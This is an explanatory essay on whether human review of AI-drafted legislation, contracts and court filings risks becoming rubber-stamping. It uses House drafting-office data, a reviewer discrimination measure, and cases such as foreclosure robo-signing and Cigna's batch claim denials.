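# Human review of AI-drafted bills, contracts and filings

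## Who approves legal texts, and the argument that review will collapse

A legal text takes effect when someone with the authority to approve it does so. Legislators vote for a bill, a company's board approves a merger agreement and an officer signs it, and a judge signs an order. People usually trust what these approvers approve because the approvers, or someone working for them, checked the text first and would have acted differently if its contents had been different. Such checking is review, and approval that would have been given whatever the text contained is rubber-stamping.

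Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now draft all of these texts in minutes. Four congressional staffers told Politico in August 2026 that AI drafting is becoming routine in the US House, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that each congressional office sets its own AI policy and that House rules do not forbid AI-written legislative material. The worry is that approvers will keep approving texts that neither they nor their helpers check any more. For Congress this is still mostly a forecast, since Politico found no bill put to a vote in either chamber that was written entirely by AI. How plausible the forecast is depends a good deal on who checks the texts now.

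### A bill in the US House

A House bill starts in a member's office, though the initial text often comes from elsewhere. Schneier on Security's *AI Will Write Complex Laws* describes lobbyists who already suggest paragraphs to lawmakers and carve out exceptions for their clients. Only a member can introduce the bill, so the member's staff are the first people responsible for checking that the draft does what the member wants.

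Members of the U.S. House typically consult the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, a group of nonpartisan lawyers who turn policy ideas into statutory language. The office describes its goal as a draft that accurately reflects the member's policy and is legally sufficient to carry it out. Under Title 2 of the U.S. Code, it writes drafts for members and advises on drafts that others have prepared, in both cases on request. It must stay impartial on policy, so it does not judge whether a bill is a good idea.

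Legal review by this office is therefore optional, and members can now decline it more easily. In *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, Burke (2025), who heads the office, told a House subcommittee that "not all clients want full legal review" and that the office had set up its first "formatting only" track. Members' staff submit their own text, and the office formats it without any legal check. The change is reasonable, because the office prepared 30,494 bills in the Congress of 2023–24, nearly three times the number that members introduced, and the new track frees its lawyers for clients who want them. But a bill can now reach the House in the standard format without any of the office's lawyers having considered what it does.

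Nobody reviews a bill's substance when it is introduced. The Speaker, advised by the parliamentarian, sends it to the committees with jurisdiction over its subject, where most of the real checking happens, if it happens at all. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), each committee receives far more bills than it can pursue in detail, and the chair picks which ones get attention. A chosen bill may get a hearing, where outside witnesses point out its strengths and weaknesses, but it can advance without one. Members then propose and vote on changes at a meeting called a markup, and a majority vote sends the bill to the full House. Committee staff write a report to go with it, which usually explains each section and shows every change to existing law, according to the official guide *How Our Laws Are Made*.

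All members of the House can vote on a bill on the floor, and most of them do not sit on the committee. Majority party leaders decide which bills come up. The House takes up most of them under a procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires a two-thirds majority. For the others, the Rules Committee, which generally acts for the majority leadership, proposes the terms of debate and the amendments that members may offer. The Congressional Research Service's *Availability of Legislative Measures in the House of Representatives (The “72-Hour Rule”)* explains a House rule that generally keeps a bill off the floor until its text has been available for 72 hours. However, no step on the floor requires anyone to have read the whole bill.

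By Burke's account, the Armed Services Committee approved the annual defense bill for 2025 by a vote of 57–1, at 1,008 pages. Members then filed more than 1,387 amendments with the Rules Committee, the House agreed to 338, and the version it passed ran to 1,484 pages. About a third of the final text was added after the committee had voted. Others may have read some of that text carefully, but it was not part of the committee's review.

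The Senate must then agree to identical text before the President, who has ten days (not counting Sundays), signs or vetoes it.

### A merger agreement

A law firm, often the buyer's, usually drafts a merger agreement by adapting one from an earlier deal. The other side's lawyers mark up the draft and send it back, and this goes on for days or weeks while specialists in tax, employment or competition law read the parts that concern them. This exchange is good at catching errors that hurt one side, because each side pays lawyers to look for them. It is worse at catching mistakes that don't visibly hurt either side, or that both firms inherited from the same older agreement.

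Next, the company's general counsel and finance staff check the business terms and whether the company's statements about itself are true, such as that it owns its patents or that nobody is suing it. Employees across the company compile the schedules, which are long lists of exceptions to those statements. Hardly anyone reads the schedules from end to end.

The board approves a merger agreement, but the directors mostly rely on other people's work to understand it. They typically get a summary with the draft, lawyers walk them through the main terms, and a bank gives an opinion on whether the price is fair. The directors ask questions and vote. In Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, they must approve the agreement and declare it advisable before the shareholders vote on it. An officer signs for the company after the board approves, though lawyers commonly collect signature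 pages ahead of time and release them once both sides confirm the final text.

### A court filing

When a party asks a court to dismiss a lawsuit, its lawyer writes and signs the motion. In US federal courts, that signature certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. Often the lawyer also attaches a proposed order, which, unlike the motion, becomes binding if the judge signs it.

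The clerk of court manages the court's records. The clerk's office checks things like the fee, the signature and the case number, and has no duty to judge the legal argument. The federal rules bar it from refusing a paper solely because of its form.

Two other readers do check the argument. The opposing lawyer gains directly from finding a false citation or a misread case. The judge's law clerk, who is usually a recent law graduate and has a different job from the clerk of court, reads both sides' papers, looks up the authorities and writes a memo or draft opinion for the judge to read before deciding. When nobody opposes the motion, the reader with the strongest motive to find errors is missing, and the judge and law clerk have a finished order with only the winning side's account of why it is right.

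### How a language model drafts, and who pays for the next page

A language model is a program trained to predict text. Given some words, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), adds a likely one to the end, and repeats this with the longer text. Its makers train it on an enormous body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. Developers can then specialise it by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on a narrower set of examples. Schneier on Security's *How AI Could Write Our Laws* describes fine-tuning a model on past amendments and the bills they belonged to, using data the US Government Publishing Office already supplies.

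Statutes and contracts reuse the same forms, and a vast number of them are public, so a model can produce a correctly structured definitions section or indemnity clause with very little prompting.

An AI-drafted clause can be wrong even when its form is correct. When a bill hands out money, the drafter has to choose between a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion and a grant, and Wade Ballou, who led the House drafting office from 2016 to 2024, told Politico that AI misses such distinctions. Another person who works with the office gave the example of a bill that defines "state" as the 50 states, which can shut Washington DC and tribal nations out of a federal program. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist, pointed to incorrect references to existing statutes. Newer tools can look up the statute before writing and test the citations afterwards, which should catch many of the bad references.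 Lookups help less with choosing between a credit and a grant, because both are lawful and read smoothly, and the right choice depends on what the member wanted.

In an early example that Gizmodo reported, the office of New York Assembly member Clyde Vanel used a program called Auto-GPT to research state law, find a gap and write a bill to fill it. Auto-GPT uses a language model to work through a task in steps without a person directing each one. It ran for a few hours, cost a few dollars and produced several bills, at least one of which the office found too wonky.

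Generating a page of a contract with AI costs far less than having a lawyer review it, as some made-up but reasonable numbers show. If a model's maker charges $25 per million tokens and a page takes 700, the page costs under two cents, or under twenty if the model uses ten times as many tokens to produce it. A lawyer who bills $300 an hour and spends three minutes on the page costs $15. At these rates, another hundred pages would cost the drafter less than $20 and take the lawyer five hours to review, at a cost of $1,500. The gap would still be large if these figures were off by a lot.

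AI removes nearly all of the drafter's work only if the drafter doesn't read the output. Someone who checks each page before sending it on still saves the typing and some of the thinking, but that is a much smaller saving. An office that forwards a draft unread leaves that checking to the next person in the chain. That seems to be happening in the House. A person who has advised the drafting office told Politico that it spends more time fixing AI-drafted legislation than it would spend drafting from scratch. This is one anonymous account, but it fits Burke's statement to Congress in March 2026, reported by The Next Web, that text from outside, whether a human or a computer produced it, often takes significantly longer to review and revise. On that evidence, AI enlarges a problem the office already had.

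### The argument

The case that review will collapse has four premises.

1. AI drafting raises the amount of legal text that people put up for approval.
2. People's capacity to review it grows far more slowly.
3. When text exceeds that capacity, institutions approve it unreviewed rather than approve less.
4. Aids to review do not close the gap, because people defer to them.

So approval stops depending on what the text says.

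The conclusion is compatible with most approved texts being fine. It claims only that approvers would have passed the bad ones just as readily.

The growth in premise 1 can come from more texts or longer ones. In *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Bar-Siman-Tov (2025) expects that generative AI could bring "massive growth in legislative texts", some of it intended to obstruct, and discusses how Italian senators submitted millions of amendments to a single bill. *AI Will Write Complex Laws* predicts that legislators will use AI to write laws more intricate than human drafters can easily manage. Requests to the House drafting office have already risen, though the size of the rise depends heavily on the period measured.

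Premise 2 depends on how long it takes to train a reviewer. Burke described a "training bottleneck" in his office, where the lawyers who are expert in an area of law must also train newcomers to it, so a team that is already behind falls further behind when it hires. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) places the AI drafts in the context of a longer decline in Congress's capacity to make policy through its own institutions.

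Premise 3 matters more than it first appears to, because without it extra text would only form a queue. The House already ignores most introduced bills, and a bill that nobody reads or votes on does no harm. The premise holds only for texts that an approver cannot comfortably leave in the queue, such as the annual defense bill, a merger with a signing date, or an unopposed motion on a crowded docket.

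Premise 4 is a claim about psychology. If it is false, the technology that produces more texts to review could also help people review them. Such tools are on sale. Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* describes companies that build AI to analyse laws as well as write them, and that have state and federal clients.

There are four main objections to the argument that review will collapse. First, drafting may never have been the limit on lawmaking, since lawmakers have long taken bill language from other states and from interest groups, as News From The States notes. Second, approvers have help from committees, counsel and federal agencies. ACUS, a federal body that studies how agencies work, says agencies commonly give Congress technical help with drafts on request. Third, better drafts may need less checking, and Bar-Siman-Tov cites work arguing that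 AI can remove inconsistencies and ambiguities from bills. Fourth, software can check machine-written drafts. The House drafting office already runs software that shows how a bill would change the US Code and, according to Hershowitz, returns an error when it cannot place a change with confidence.

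## What separates review from rubber-stamping

The argument that review will collapse assumes that approvals now depend on what is in the text, and one of the main objections assumes that committees, counsel and staff will make sure they continue to. Both assumptions are hard to check from outside, because a bill that passed after careful checking leaves much the same record as one that would have passed whatever it contained.

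People use "review" for several different acts. Reading means going through the words, and understanding means knowing what they would do, such as who would owe a tax or which party would bear the loss if a factory burned down before a sale closed. Approval gives the text its legal effect, and a person can approve a text without reading or understanding any of it. In delegated review, someone else reads and understands the text for the approver and reports back. A junior lawyer may understand every page of a merger agreement but have no say over whether it takes effect, while the director who votes for it has seen only the summary. Whether the director had a duty to read the agreement sometimes matters legally, but a director can read every page and still vote the same way whatever it contains.

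### The discrimination test

Call a text defective if the approver would reject it or send it back on learning what it does. Let d be the probability that a reviewer rejects or amends a defective text, and f the probability that the same reviewer rejects or amends a sound one. Then

discrimination = d − f

A perfect reviewer scores 1. A reviewer whose decisions are unrelated to the text's quality scores 0, and so does a reviewer who approves everything, good or bad.

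Suppose 10 of 1,000 texts are defective and a reviewer rejects 10. If those are the 10 defective ones, then d = 10/10 and f = 0/990, so discrimination is 1. If the reviewer picked 10 texts at random, each text would have a 1% chance of rejection, defective or not, so discrimination would be 0 on average and close to 0 in a single run. About nine times in ten, the random picks would include no defective texts.

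An outsider who sees only the number of rejections can't tell these two reviewers apart.

| How the reviewer decides | Defective texts rejected, of 10 | Sound texts rejected, of 990 | Approval rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects exactly the defective ones | 10 | 0 | 99% | 1 |
| Catches half of them and wrongly rejects five others | 5 | 5 | 99% | 0.49 |
| Rejects 10 at random (average) | 0.1 | 9.9 | 99% | 0 |
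| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Rejects half at random (average) | 5 | 495 | 50% | 0 |

A reviewer who rejects half of all texts, whether sound or defective, looks strict but is useless. Useful review depends on discrimination, the rejection rate for defective texts (d) minus the rejection rate for sound ones (f). If p is the share of texts that are defective, the overall rejection rate is p × d + (1 − p) × f, or f + p × discrimination, so discrimination barely affects the total when defects are rare. If 1% of texts are defective, replacing a perfect reviewer with one who approves everything would raise the approval rate only from 99% to 100%. Review could therefore fail without a noticeable change in how often a legislature, board or court approves texts.

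Agreement between reviewers is no better as evidence of real review. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a monograph on AI systems that write software, gives the example of two graders who pass everything and so agree 100% of the time. Statisticians often correct for chance agreement with kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. For these two graders, chance alone predicts 100% agreement, so kappa is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Two signatures on a contract are equally weak evidence if both people sign everything.

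Measuring discrimination properly requires a set of texts already sorted into defective and sound without relying on the reviewer. Even then, the measurement is unreliable if defects are rare. In another of Jarmak's examples, 20 items in 1,000 are defective, so an ordinary sample of 100 contains about two, and a single miss changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. The remedy is to sample far more defective items than would turn up naturally. Legislatures and boards would rarely run such a test on themselves, so most claims about how well approvers check legal texts, including the optimistic ones, rest on indirect evidence.

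A reviewer's ability to tell defective drafts from sound ones can also differ by type of defect. A tax specialist may catch every mistake in a contract's tax clauses and miss a broken termination clause. What counts as a defect also depends on the approver. Senators who disagree about a subsidy will disagree about whether a bill containing it is defective, though they would probably agree that a cross-reference to a nonexistent section is a defect.

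### Four hard cases

If a senator reads no bills but listens to counsel who reads them all, the senator's votes still depend on the text, and it would be odd to call them a rubber stamp just because someone else did the reading. A hypothetical example shows how strong that dependence is. Counsel flags 90% of defective bills and mistakenly flags 10% of sound ones, so counsel's discrimination, the difference between the two rates, is 0.8. The senator votes no on 70% of flagged bills and 20% of the rest, a difference of 0.5. The senator therefore votes against 65% of defective bills and 25% of sound ones, so the discrimination of the two together is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

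Whenever the senator knows nothing about the text except whether counsel gave a warning, each link in the chain multiplies the discrimination of the one before it. The chain therefore can't do better than the person who read the text, and its discrimination drops to zero if anyone along the way ignores the warnings. Long chains lose a good deal even when everyone is fairly conscientious, since four links at 0.8 each come to about 0.41. Separate readers who report directly to the approver can make up some of that loss, because one may catch what another misses.

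A director who reads every page of an agreement without understanding any of it appears to have reviewed it, but the vote can't depend on what the agreement does. The exception is when the director notices something and asks someone who does understand it. Understanding is usually partial. Most directors can follow a price and a closing date, but far fewer can follow how a limit on damages interacts with the definition of fraud, so the same director may be able to review some pages and only read others.

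A reader who understands the text but has no power to change it can't, by reading alone, affect what takes effect. Jarmak draws a similar line in software between an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the program runs anyway, and a gate, where a rejection stops the program. A member of Congress who can vote on a bill but can't offer amendments is somewhere in between, able to vote no but unlikely to reject a huge bill over one bad clause. For such a member, discrimination may be high for defects that ruin the whole bill and near zero for the others, which is a large part of the trouble with omnibus bills.

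The hardest case is the reviewer who never rejects anything because drafters expect a check and so send only sound texts. This reviewer approves 100% of texts, as a rubber stamp does, but still discriminates, because they would catch a defective text if they received one. A definition of rubber-stamping therefore has to cover the texts that drafters would send if they expected nobody to look, as well as the texts they actually send. An outsider could tell this reviewer from a rubber stamp by slipping in a defective text and seeing whether the reviewer catches it.

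The expectation of review can deter careless drafting, but the effect may last only until drafters find out that the reviewer has stopped reading. It also prevents only defects that the drafter knows about or would find by looking. Someone who forwards an AI draft unread may send a defect they would never have written themselves, though expecting a check still helps if it makes them read the draft first.

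### Foreclosure affidavits

Good evidence of rubber-stamping is hard to get because the people involved seldom have a reason to describe it. One of the clearest American examples came out through a lawsuit.

In many US states a lender has to go to court to foreclose on a home. If the facts aren't in real dispute, the judge can decide from written evidence. The lender then files an affidavit, a sworn statement in which someone at the company handling the loan attests to what the borrower owes and that the attached loan documents are true copies. In June 2010 a lawyer for Nicolle Bradbury, a homeowner in Maine, questioned Jeffrey Stephan, who had signed the affidavit in her case. According to the transcript, *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), he led a team of 14 at GMAC Mortgage and signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, or about 400 a day. The practice became known as "robo-signing".

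Stephan said that outside lawyers uploaded an affidavit with the figures already in it. His staff printed it, stamped his name on it and brought it to him. He compared the balance, interest, late charges and escrow with the figures in the company's computer system, looked at the borrower's name and the due date, and signed. He didn't read every paragraph. Neither he nor anyone in his department checked that all the exhibits were attached, and he didn't inspect the ones that were. His staff then took the affidavit to a notary without him.

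He estimated that each of these affidavits took five to ten minutes. At five minutes each, 96 affidavits would fill an eight-hour day, but he was signing around 400 documents of various types a day. If he worked eight hours without a break, that averaged 72 seconds per document. Some documents were surely quicker than others, but either his estimate was too high or these affidavits were a small share of what he signed.

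Signing quickly suggests rubber-stamping, though someone who knows a short form well might still check it properly in a minute. Stephan's own answers are stronger evidence. Bradbury's lawyer asked if it was correct that he did not know whether any part of an affidavit was true except the due date and the balances. "That could be correct," he said, and when pressed, "That is correct." He also said he checked the figures, so his discrimination for a wrong balance may have been well above zero. His discrimination for the rest of the affidavit was zero, because a false statement he never looked at could not have changed whether he signed.

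The Bradbury affidavit had this kind of defect. Levy, dissenting in *Federal National Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury* in Maine's highest court in 2011, noted that the affidavit claimed to attach true copies of the loan documents but left out an agreement modifying the loan's terms. The affidavit also said that GMAC had transferred the mortgage to Fannie Mae, the government-backed mortgage company, in September 2007, yet GMAC signed the modification as the mortgage holder a month later. Anyone who compared the affidavit with the loan file would have had a reason to stop. Stephan testified that loan modifications showed up in the computer system he consulted, and that he didn't know whether the affidavits mentioned them.

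The judge, who came next, had little chance of noticing. As Levy explained, a witness in court faces scrutiny, but a careless or dishonest person can easily produce an affidavit that looks trustworthy. The judge may have read the affidavit closely, but it described checks that nobody had made.

According to Justia's *Federal Nat'l Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury*, the trial court found that the affidavit was in bad faith and ordered Fannie Mae to pay the legal fees Bradbury had incurred proving it. The trial court did not hold GMAC in contempt, and the high court upheld that decision. Levy wanted a fuller inquiry, partly because a Florida court had already sanctioned GMAC for the same practices in 2006.

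The problem went far beyond one signer. Federal examiners interviewed staff at mortgage companies and reviewed about 2,800 foreclosure files, according to the FDIC, which insures US bank deposits. The *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011), by three bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, OCC and OTS), reported that people who signed affidavits often had not personally checked them and did not know the facts they swore to. It also found that staffing was inadequate for the growing number of foreclosures. In July 2011, the Federal Reserve told the House Financial Services Committee that the companies' internal audits had failed to identify specific weaknesses.

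According to HUD OIG, the inspector general of the US housing department, Bank of America announced in October 2010 that its own review had found no problems, but that it would resubmit 102,000 affidavits anyway. Resubmitting them might have been a precaution, but it is a lot of work for a company confident in the originals.

### Cigna's denials

Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before a health insurer denies it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records from Cigna, one of the largest US insurers. Its doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 through a system called PXDX, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year.

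Cigna used an algorithm to check the test or procedure on each claim against a list of the diagnoses for which the company considered it acceptable. Claims that didn't match went to a doctor, who signed the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. The doctors were approving denials, so a doctor who really reviewed them would sometimes have refused to sign.

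The doctors' failure to open the patient's file is more telling than the 1.2 seconds, because nothing in an unopened file can affect the decision. The denials still depended on the codes, and the algorithm may have been right about most of them. The system as a whole could therefore have had some ability to tell valid claims from invalid ones, but the doctor's signature, which the law required, added nothing to that ability.

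Nick van Terheyden's claim shows how reading a patient's file could have changed a decision. Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying he had no previously documented deficiency. An outside reviewer looked at his medical record and found the test necessary because it had confirmed a deficiency. We can't infer from one reversal how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. Appeals are also a poor guide, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal, and those with strong cases were probably more likely to do so.

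An earlier decision at Cigna shows that approval rates are poor evidence of whether anyone read the files. In 2014 the company was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the files. Officials estimated that adding the test to the PXDX list would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and they added it. Cigna went from paying every claim to refusing thousands, and no doctor read the files before or after the change. Former executives said that processing a denial the normal way could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests, so careful review rarely paid for itself on small claims.

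Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" to describe PXDX as letting doctors reject claims without examining them. The company said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, but declined to give further details. But Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told the reporters that no doctor or nurse reviewed PXDX cases.

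### Judges who sign the prosecution's findings

After the courts uphold a death sentence, the prisoner can usually bring a further challenge, known as a habeas proceeding, often based on evidence the jury never heard. The lawyers may propose findings of fact for the trial judge to adopt, and later courts tend to treat the judge's findings as correct. In a 2018 Houston Law Review study, *The Problem of Rubber Stamping in State Capital Habeas Proceedings*, Jordan Steiker, James Marcus and Thea Posel complained that judges in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, routinely adopted the prosecutors' proposed findings word for word.

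How particular orders came about is stronger evidence of rubber-stamping than a high rate of adoption. Prosecutors may usually have the better argument, and a judge who has studied the evidence and agrees with one side saves time by signing that side's draft. The Death Penalty Information Center, a nonprofit that tracks capital cases, describes how the judge in the case of a Texas prisoner named Castillo adopted the prosecution's findings and order, changing only the signature line, without letting Castillo's lawyers propose findings or respond. A judge in that position might read every word and still not know which findings the defense would have disputed.

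In the Alabama case of Doyle Hamm, state courts adopted an 89-page order one business day after receiving it from the attorney general's office, and left the word "proposed" in the title. A judge could read 89 pages in a day, but checking them against a trial record would take much longer. The leftover word is better evidence of how closely the order was reviewed, because it was an accidental test. Anyone editing the order with a little care would have removed it. Missing something so trivial doesn't prove that the judge would have missed a serious mistake, but it is hard to square with a close reading.

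Few approvals leave evidence this clear. In software review, for example, an approval without comments could come from a careful reader with nothing to add or from someone who approved the change without reading it.

### Legislators who follow trusted colleagues

If review meant reading the whole text personally, most legislators would fail on most bills. Political scientists have a good answer to this complaint, which is that legislators rely on informed colleagues. John Kingdon's *Congressmen's Voting Decisions* (1973) draws on interviews with US House members about particular votes and describes how heavily they relied on fellow members. Donald Matthews and James Stimson's *Yeas and Nays* (1975) makes this reliance central to its account, in which members facing a long run of votes on unfamiliar subjects take their cue from a colleague who knows the subject and shares their general outlook.

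It is sensible for members to rely on trusted colleagues instead of reading every bill. A member who tried to read everything would understand much of it badly, while a colleague on the relevant committee may have spent years on the subject. The colleague also knows things the text leaves out, such as which groups oppose the bill and what the alternatives were. Colleagues have a reason to give good advice too, because members stop asking those who mislead them. On this view, a House where most members read almost nothing could still have high discrimination, and asking everyone to read every bill would make its decisions worse.

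Cue-taking can work as the argument claims, with a colleague in the role that diligent counsel played for the senator, but only if somebody in the chain reads the text and has a reason to report what they find. Evidence that members follow cues doesn't show whether either condition holds, because members would follow a colleague who was passing on someone else's cue just as they would follow one who had read the bill. If 200 members take their cue from one person, their 200 votes reflect at most one person's review.

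GMAC's affidavits show how review can look complete even if no one has read the documents, because each person can rely on someone else to check them. Stephan testified that he relied on the outside lawyers to make sure the documents were accurate. The judge relied on Stephan's oath and on a notary's statement that he had sworn it in person. Counsel for GMAC and Fannie Mae blocked questions about how the lawyers prepared the documents, citing attorney-client privilege, so it is unknown what the lawyers checked.

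Congress has one advantage here, since a bill usually has opponents who gain from finding its flaws. Their warnings are most useful on questions that divide the parties, because they are less likely to look for a mistake that hurts neither side or a favor that both sides wanted. A colleague who put a client's exception into the bill knows what it does and has good reason to keep quiet about it. The House added about a third of the 2025 defense bill after the committee had voted, so a cue from a committee member could draw on the committee's work for only the other two-thirds.

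AI drafting makes the first condition in particular harder to meet. Until recently, even when nobody else read a bill, the person who wrote it had usually read it carefully, and the sponsor could ask that person what a clause was for. If a model writes the clause and the sponsor's office forwards it unread, the colleague giving the cue may have no one to ask.

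## How much more legal text AI drafting brings

The argument that review will collapse assumes that AI drafting increases the amount of legal text people submit for approval. Two American institutions keep good enough counts to test this. In the federal courts, filings by people without lawyers have grown sharply since chatbots arrived. The number of bills in the House of Representatives has also grown a lot, but mostly before chatbots were available.

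### The House before chatbots

These figures come from 2025 testimony by Burke, the head of the House drafting office. The staffing figures are for the second year of each Congress.

| Congress | Bills introduced in the House | Lawyers in the drafting office | Average experience, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 114th (2015–16) | 6,536 | not given | not given |
| 115th (2017–18) | 7,401 | 47 | 15.5 |
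| 116th (2019–20) | 9,067 | 53 | 12.8 |
| 117th (2021–22) | 9,709 | 59 | 12.3 |
| 118th (2023–24) | 10,564 | 68 | 11.4 |

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so the 118th was the first Congress whose staff could have used it from the start. The number of bills rose 62% between the 114th and the 118th, but nearly four fifths of that increase came by the end of the 117th, so something else drove most of it. Bill counts also depend on House rules. The 118th was the first Congress since 1977 with more than 10,000 House bills, and Burke notes that limits on co-sponsorship had produced many duplicate bills at that time.

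The office's work grew along with the number of bills. In the 118th Congress it prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments, with 46% more amendments than in the 114th. Its 68 lawyers therefore averaged about 760 documents each over two years, or roughly three every two working days. Many were presumably short or close copies of earlier drafts.

The number of lawyers rose 45% between the 115th and 118th Congresses, keeping pace with the number of bills, which rose 43%. But the new lawyers were less experienced, so the office's combined legal experience rose only about 6%. In 2018, 19% of its lawyers had at least 30 years of service and 40% had less than ten. By April 2025, those shares were 9% and 56%. Whether headcount or combined experience matters more depends on the bill. A lawyer in her second year can probably draft a bill that renames a post office, but learning how a new tax credit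 will interact with the rest of the tax code takes much longer.

The office has kept asking for money to grow. Burke's predecessor requested $15.3 million for fiscal year 2025 (Ballou, 2024, *Statement of E. Wade Ballou, Jr., Legislative Counsel*), and Burke requested $18.4 million for the following year, about 20% more. Burke planned to hire 11 lawyers in a single year instead of the usual four to six. Four of them had worked there before, so they could start drafting and training others immediately. By the end of 2025 the office had 78 lawyers, according to The Next Web.

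### Why requests rose both 72% and 5.7%

Politico's August 2026 report on AI-drafted bills cited a 72% rise in requests to the office. That figure is correct but covers only the first 60 days of the 119th Congress, in early 2025, when the office received 5,623 requests, up from 3,271 in the same period two years earlier.

Burke compared longer periods in testimony for a March 17, 2026 hearing (House Appropriations Committee, *Budget Hearing*, 2026). The Next Web reports that the office received 23,239 requests in the first 13 months of the 119th Congress, compared with 21,979 in the same period of the 118th. That is a rise of 5.7%.

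Subtracting the first 60 days from each total leaves 17,616 requests for the remaining eleven months or so, compared with 18,708 in the previous Congress. If the office counted requests the same way both times, that is a drop of about 6%. Much of the opening rush was probably work that would otherwise have come later. Republicans held the House, the Senate and the presidency in January 2025, unlike two years earlier, so their members had more reason to arrive with bills they expected to pass. Later that year the government shut down for 43 days, and C-SPAN (2025) noted that the House was in session for fewer hours as a result.

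Neither percentage isolates the effect of AI, because both count every request, whether or not AI wrote the attached text, and staff could use ChatGPT in both of the periods that Burke compared. The House's rollout of Microsoft's Copilot came too late to explain the rush. Offices could sign up from January 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, and Wilson (2026), in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, dated the start of training to February. Other causes are plausible too. BPC Action (2026), the advocacy arm of a Washington think tank, pointed House appropriators to *Loper Bright*, the 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The decision gives Congress more reason to spell out what it means,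 which requires more drafting.

In those first 60 days requests rose 72%, but the number of bills introduced rose only 39%, from 1,259 to 1,744. AI could explain this gap if it made drafting easier, because staff would try out more ideas for each one that a member took up. But requests come before introductions, so a sudden rush of requests would also create a temporary gap.

AI could even reduce the number of requests, because a staffer who gets a passable draft from a chatbot may never contact the office. Delays at the office may also lead members to introduce AI drafts directly, according to The Insider's *Сотрудники Конгресса США массово пишут законопроекты через ChatGPT и Claude*, a Russian-language summary of Politico's reporting. A raw count also treats a request for a new health program the same as one on the "formatting only" track, which skips legal review. Burke's 2025 testimony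 gave no figure for how many requests take that track, so we can't tell how much text now passes through the office without a lawyer checking it.

### What the AI drafts are like

The better evidence for an AI effect in the House is the anonymous complaint that AI drafts take longer to fix than to write. Politico interviewed eight officials who deal with the office or used to. Burke wrote in his 2026 testimony, "In the near term, we are bracing for AI to expand our workload."

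Extra time per draft could matter more than extra drafts. Suppose a fifth of requests now arrive with an AI draft attached, and each of those takes 50% longer than it otherwise would. The office's work would grow by 10% with no additional requests, which is more than the whole 5.7%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the request count is a poor measure of the strain. It would be much better to count the requests that arrive with machine-written text and the hours lawyers spend on each.

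A specialist would notice the kind of errors Politico's sources described, such as confusing a tax credit with a grant, but a busy generalist might not. Hershowitz, the lawyer and technologist who warned about wrong citations, expects the volume to get much worse. "You had a problem that was already at 10," he told Politico. "Now you multiply it by 100." Request counts so far have not risen on anything like that scale.

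Politico found that no bill voted on in either chamber has turned out to be entirely AI-written, but this is only partly reassuring. One staffer said that staff who use AI tend not to talk about it. Someone usually edits a bill, so few would ever be entirely AI-written, and the finding doesn't rule out long bills with a few AI-written sections.

The clearest public trace of AI in the House is a mistake by the office of Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican. In the summer of 2026 the office filed an amendment to the annual defense bill with a summary that began with garbled text, a time stamp and the words "Claude responded:". Luna said her staffer had used AI for the summary but not for the amendment itself. The mistake suggests that nobody read the first line of the summary before it entered the public record, though it proves little about the amendment.

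Other staff do use AI for legislative text. A Republican aide told The Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that he writes appropriations amendments with Copilot. South Dakota state senator Amber Hulse, who like her colleagues has no full-time staff, uses AI to write legislation and for many other tasks. House guidance bars staff from using AI to *finalize* legislation, but most of the staffers in those interviews didn't know the rules, and nobody could name a case of the House enforcing them.

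AI drafting may also make staff less able to check the text before it reaches the lawyers. Burke described drafting sessions as the main way his office teaches staff to understand legislation and explain it to their members, and said the workload already leaves too little time for these sessions. *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* (Moon, 2026) relays a related worry from Politico's reporting that staff who draft with AI learn the issue less deeply. A staffer who pasted in a definition from a chatbot probably can't warn the member about it the way they could after arguing over it with a drafting lawyer for an hour.

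The office's lawyers can't use the commercial chatbots that produce much of what they receive. Charlotte Lee, who helped design the office's bill-comparison software, called this "a complete incongruency". A staff group is now evaluating Copilot for tasks such as legal research.

### Governments that draft with AI on purpose

In Congress, individual staffers began using AI for drafting largely on their own. A few governments have adopted AI drafting as policy or passed a law drafted by AI.

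- Porto Alegre, a city in Brazil, has an ordinance that a councillor drafted with ChatGPT. The council passed it in 2023, and he revealed how he had written it only afterwards. It stops the city from charging residents for replacing stolen water meters.
- The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that it would use AI to help write new laws and amend existing ones. Its government expected this to speed up lawmaking by 70%.
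- Virginia's governor ordered an AI review of the state's regulations in July 2025. The software was to look for rules that conflict with statutes, duplicate each other or use more words than they need.
- The US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, as ProPublica reported in January 2026.

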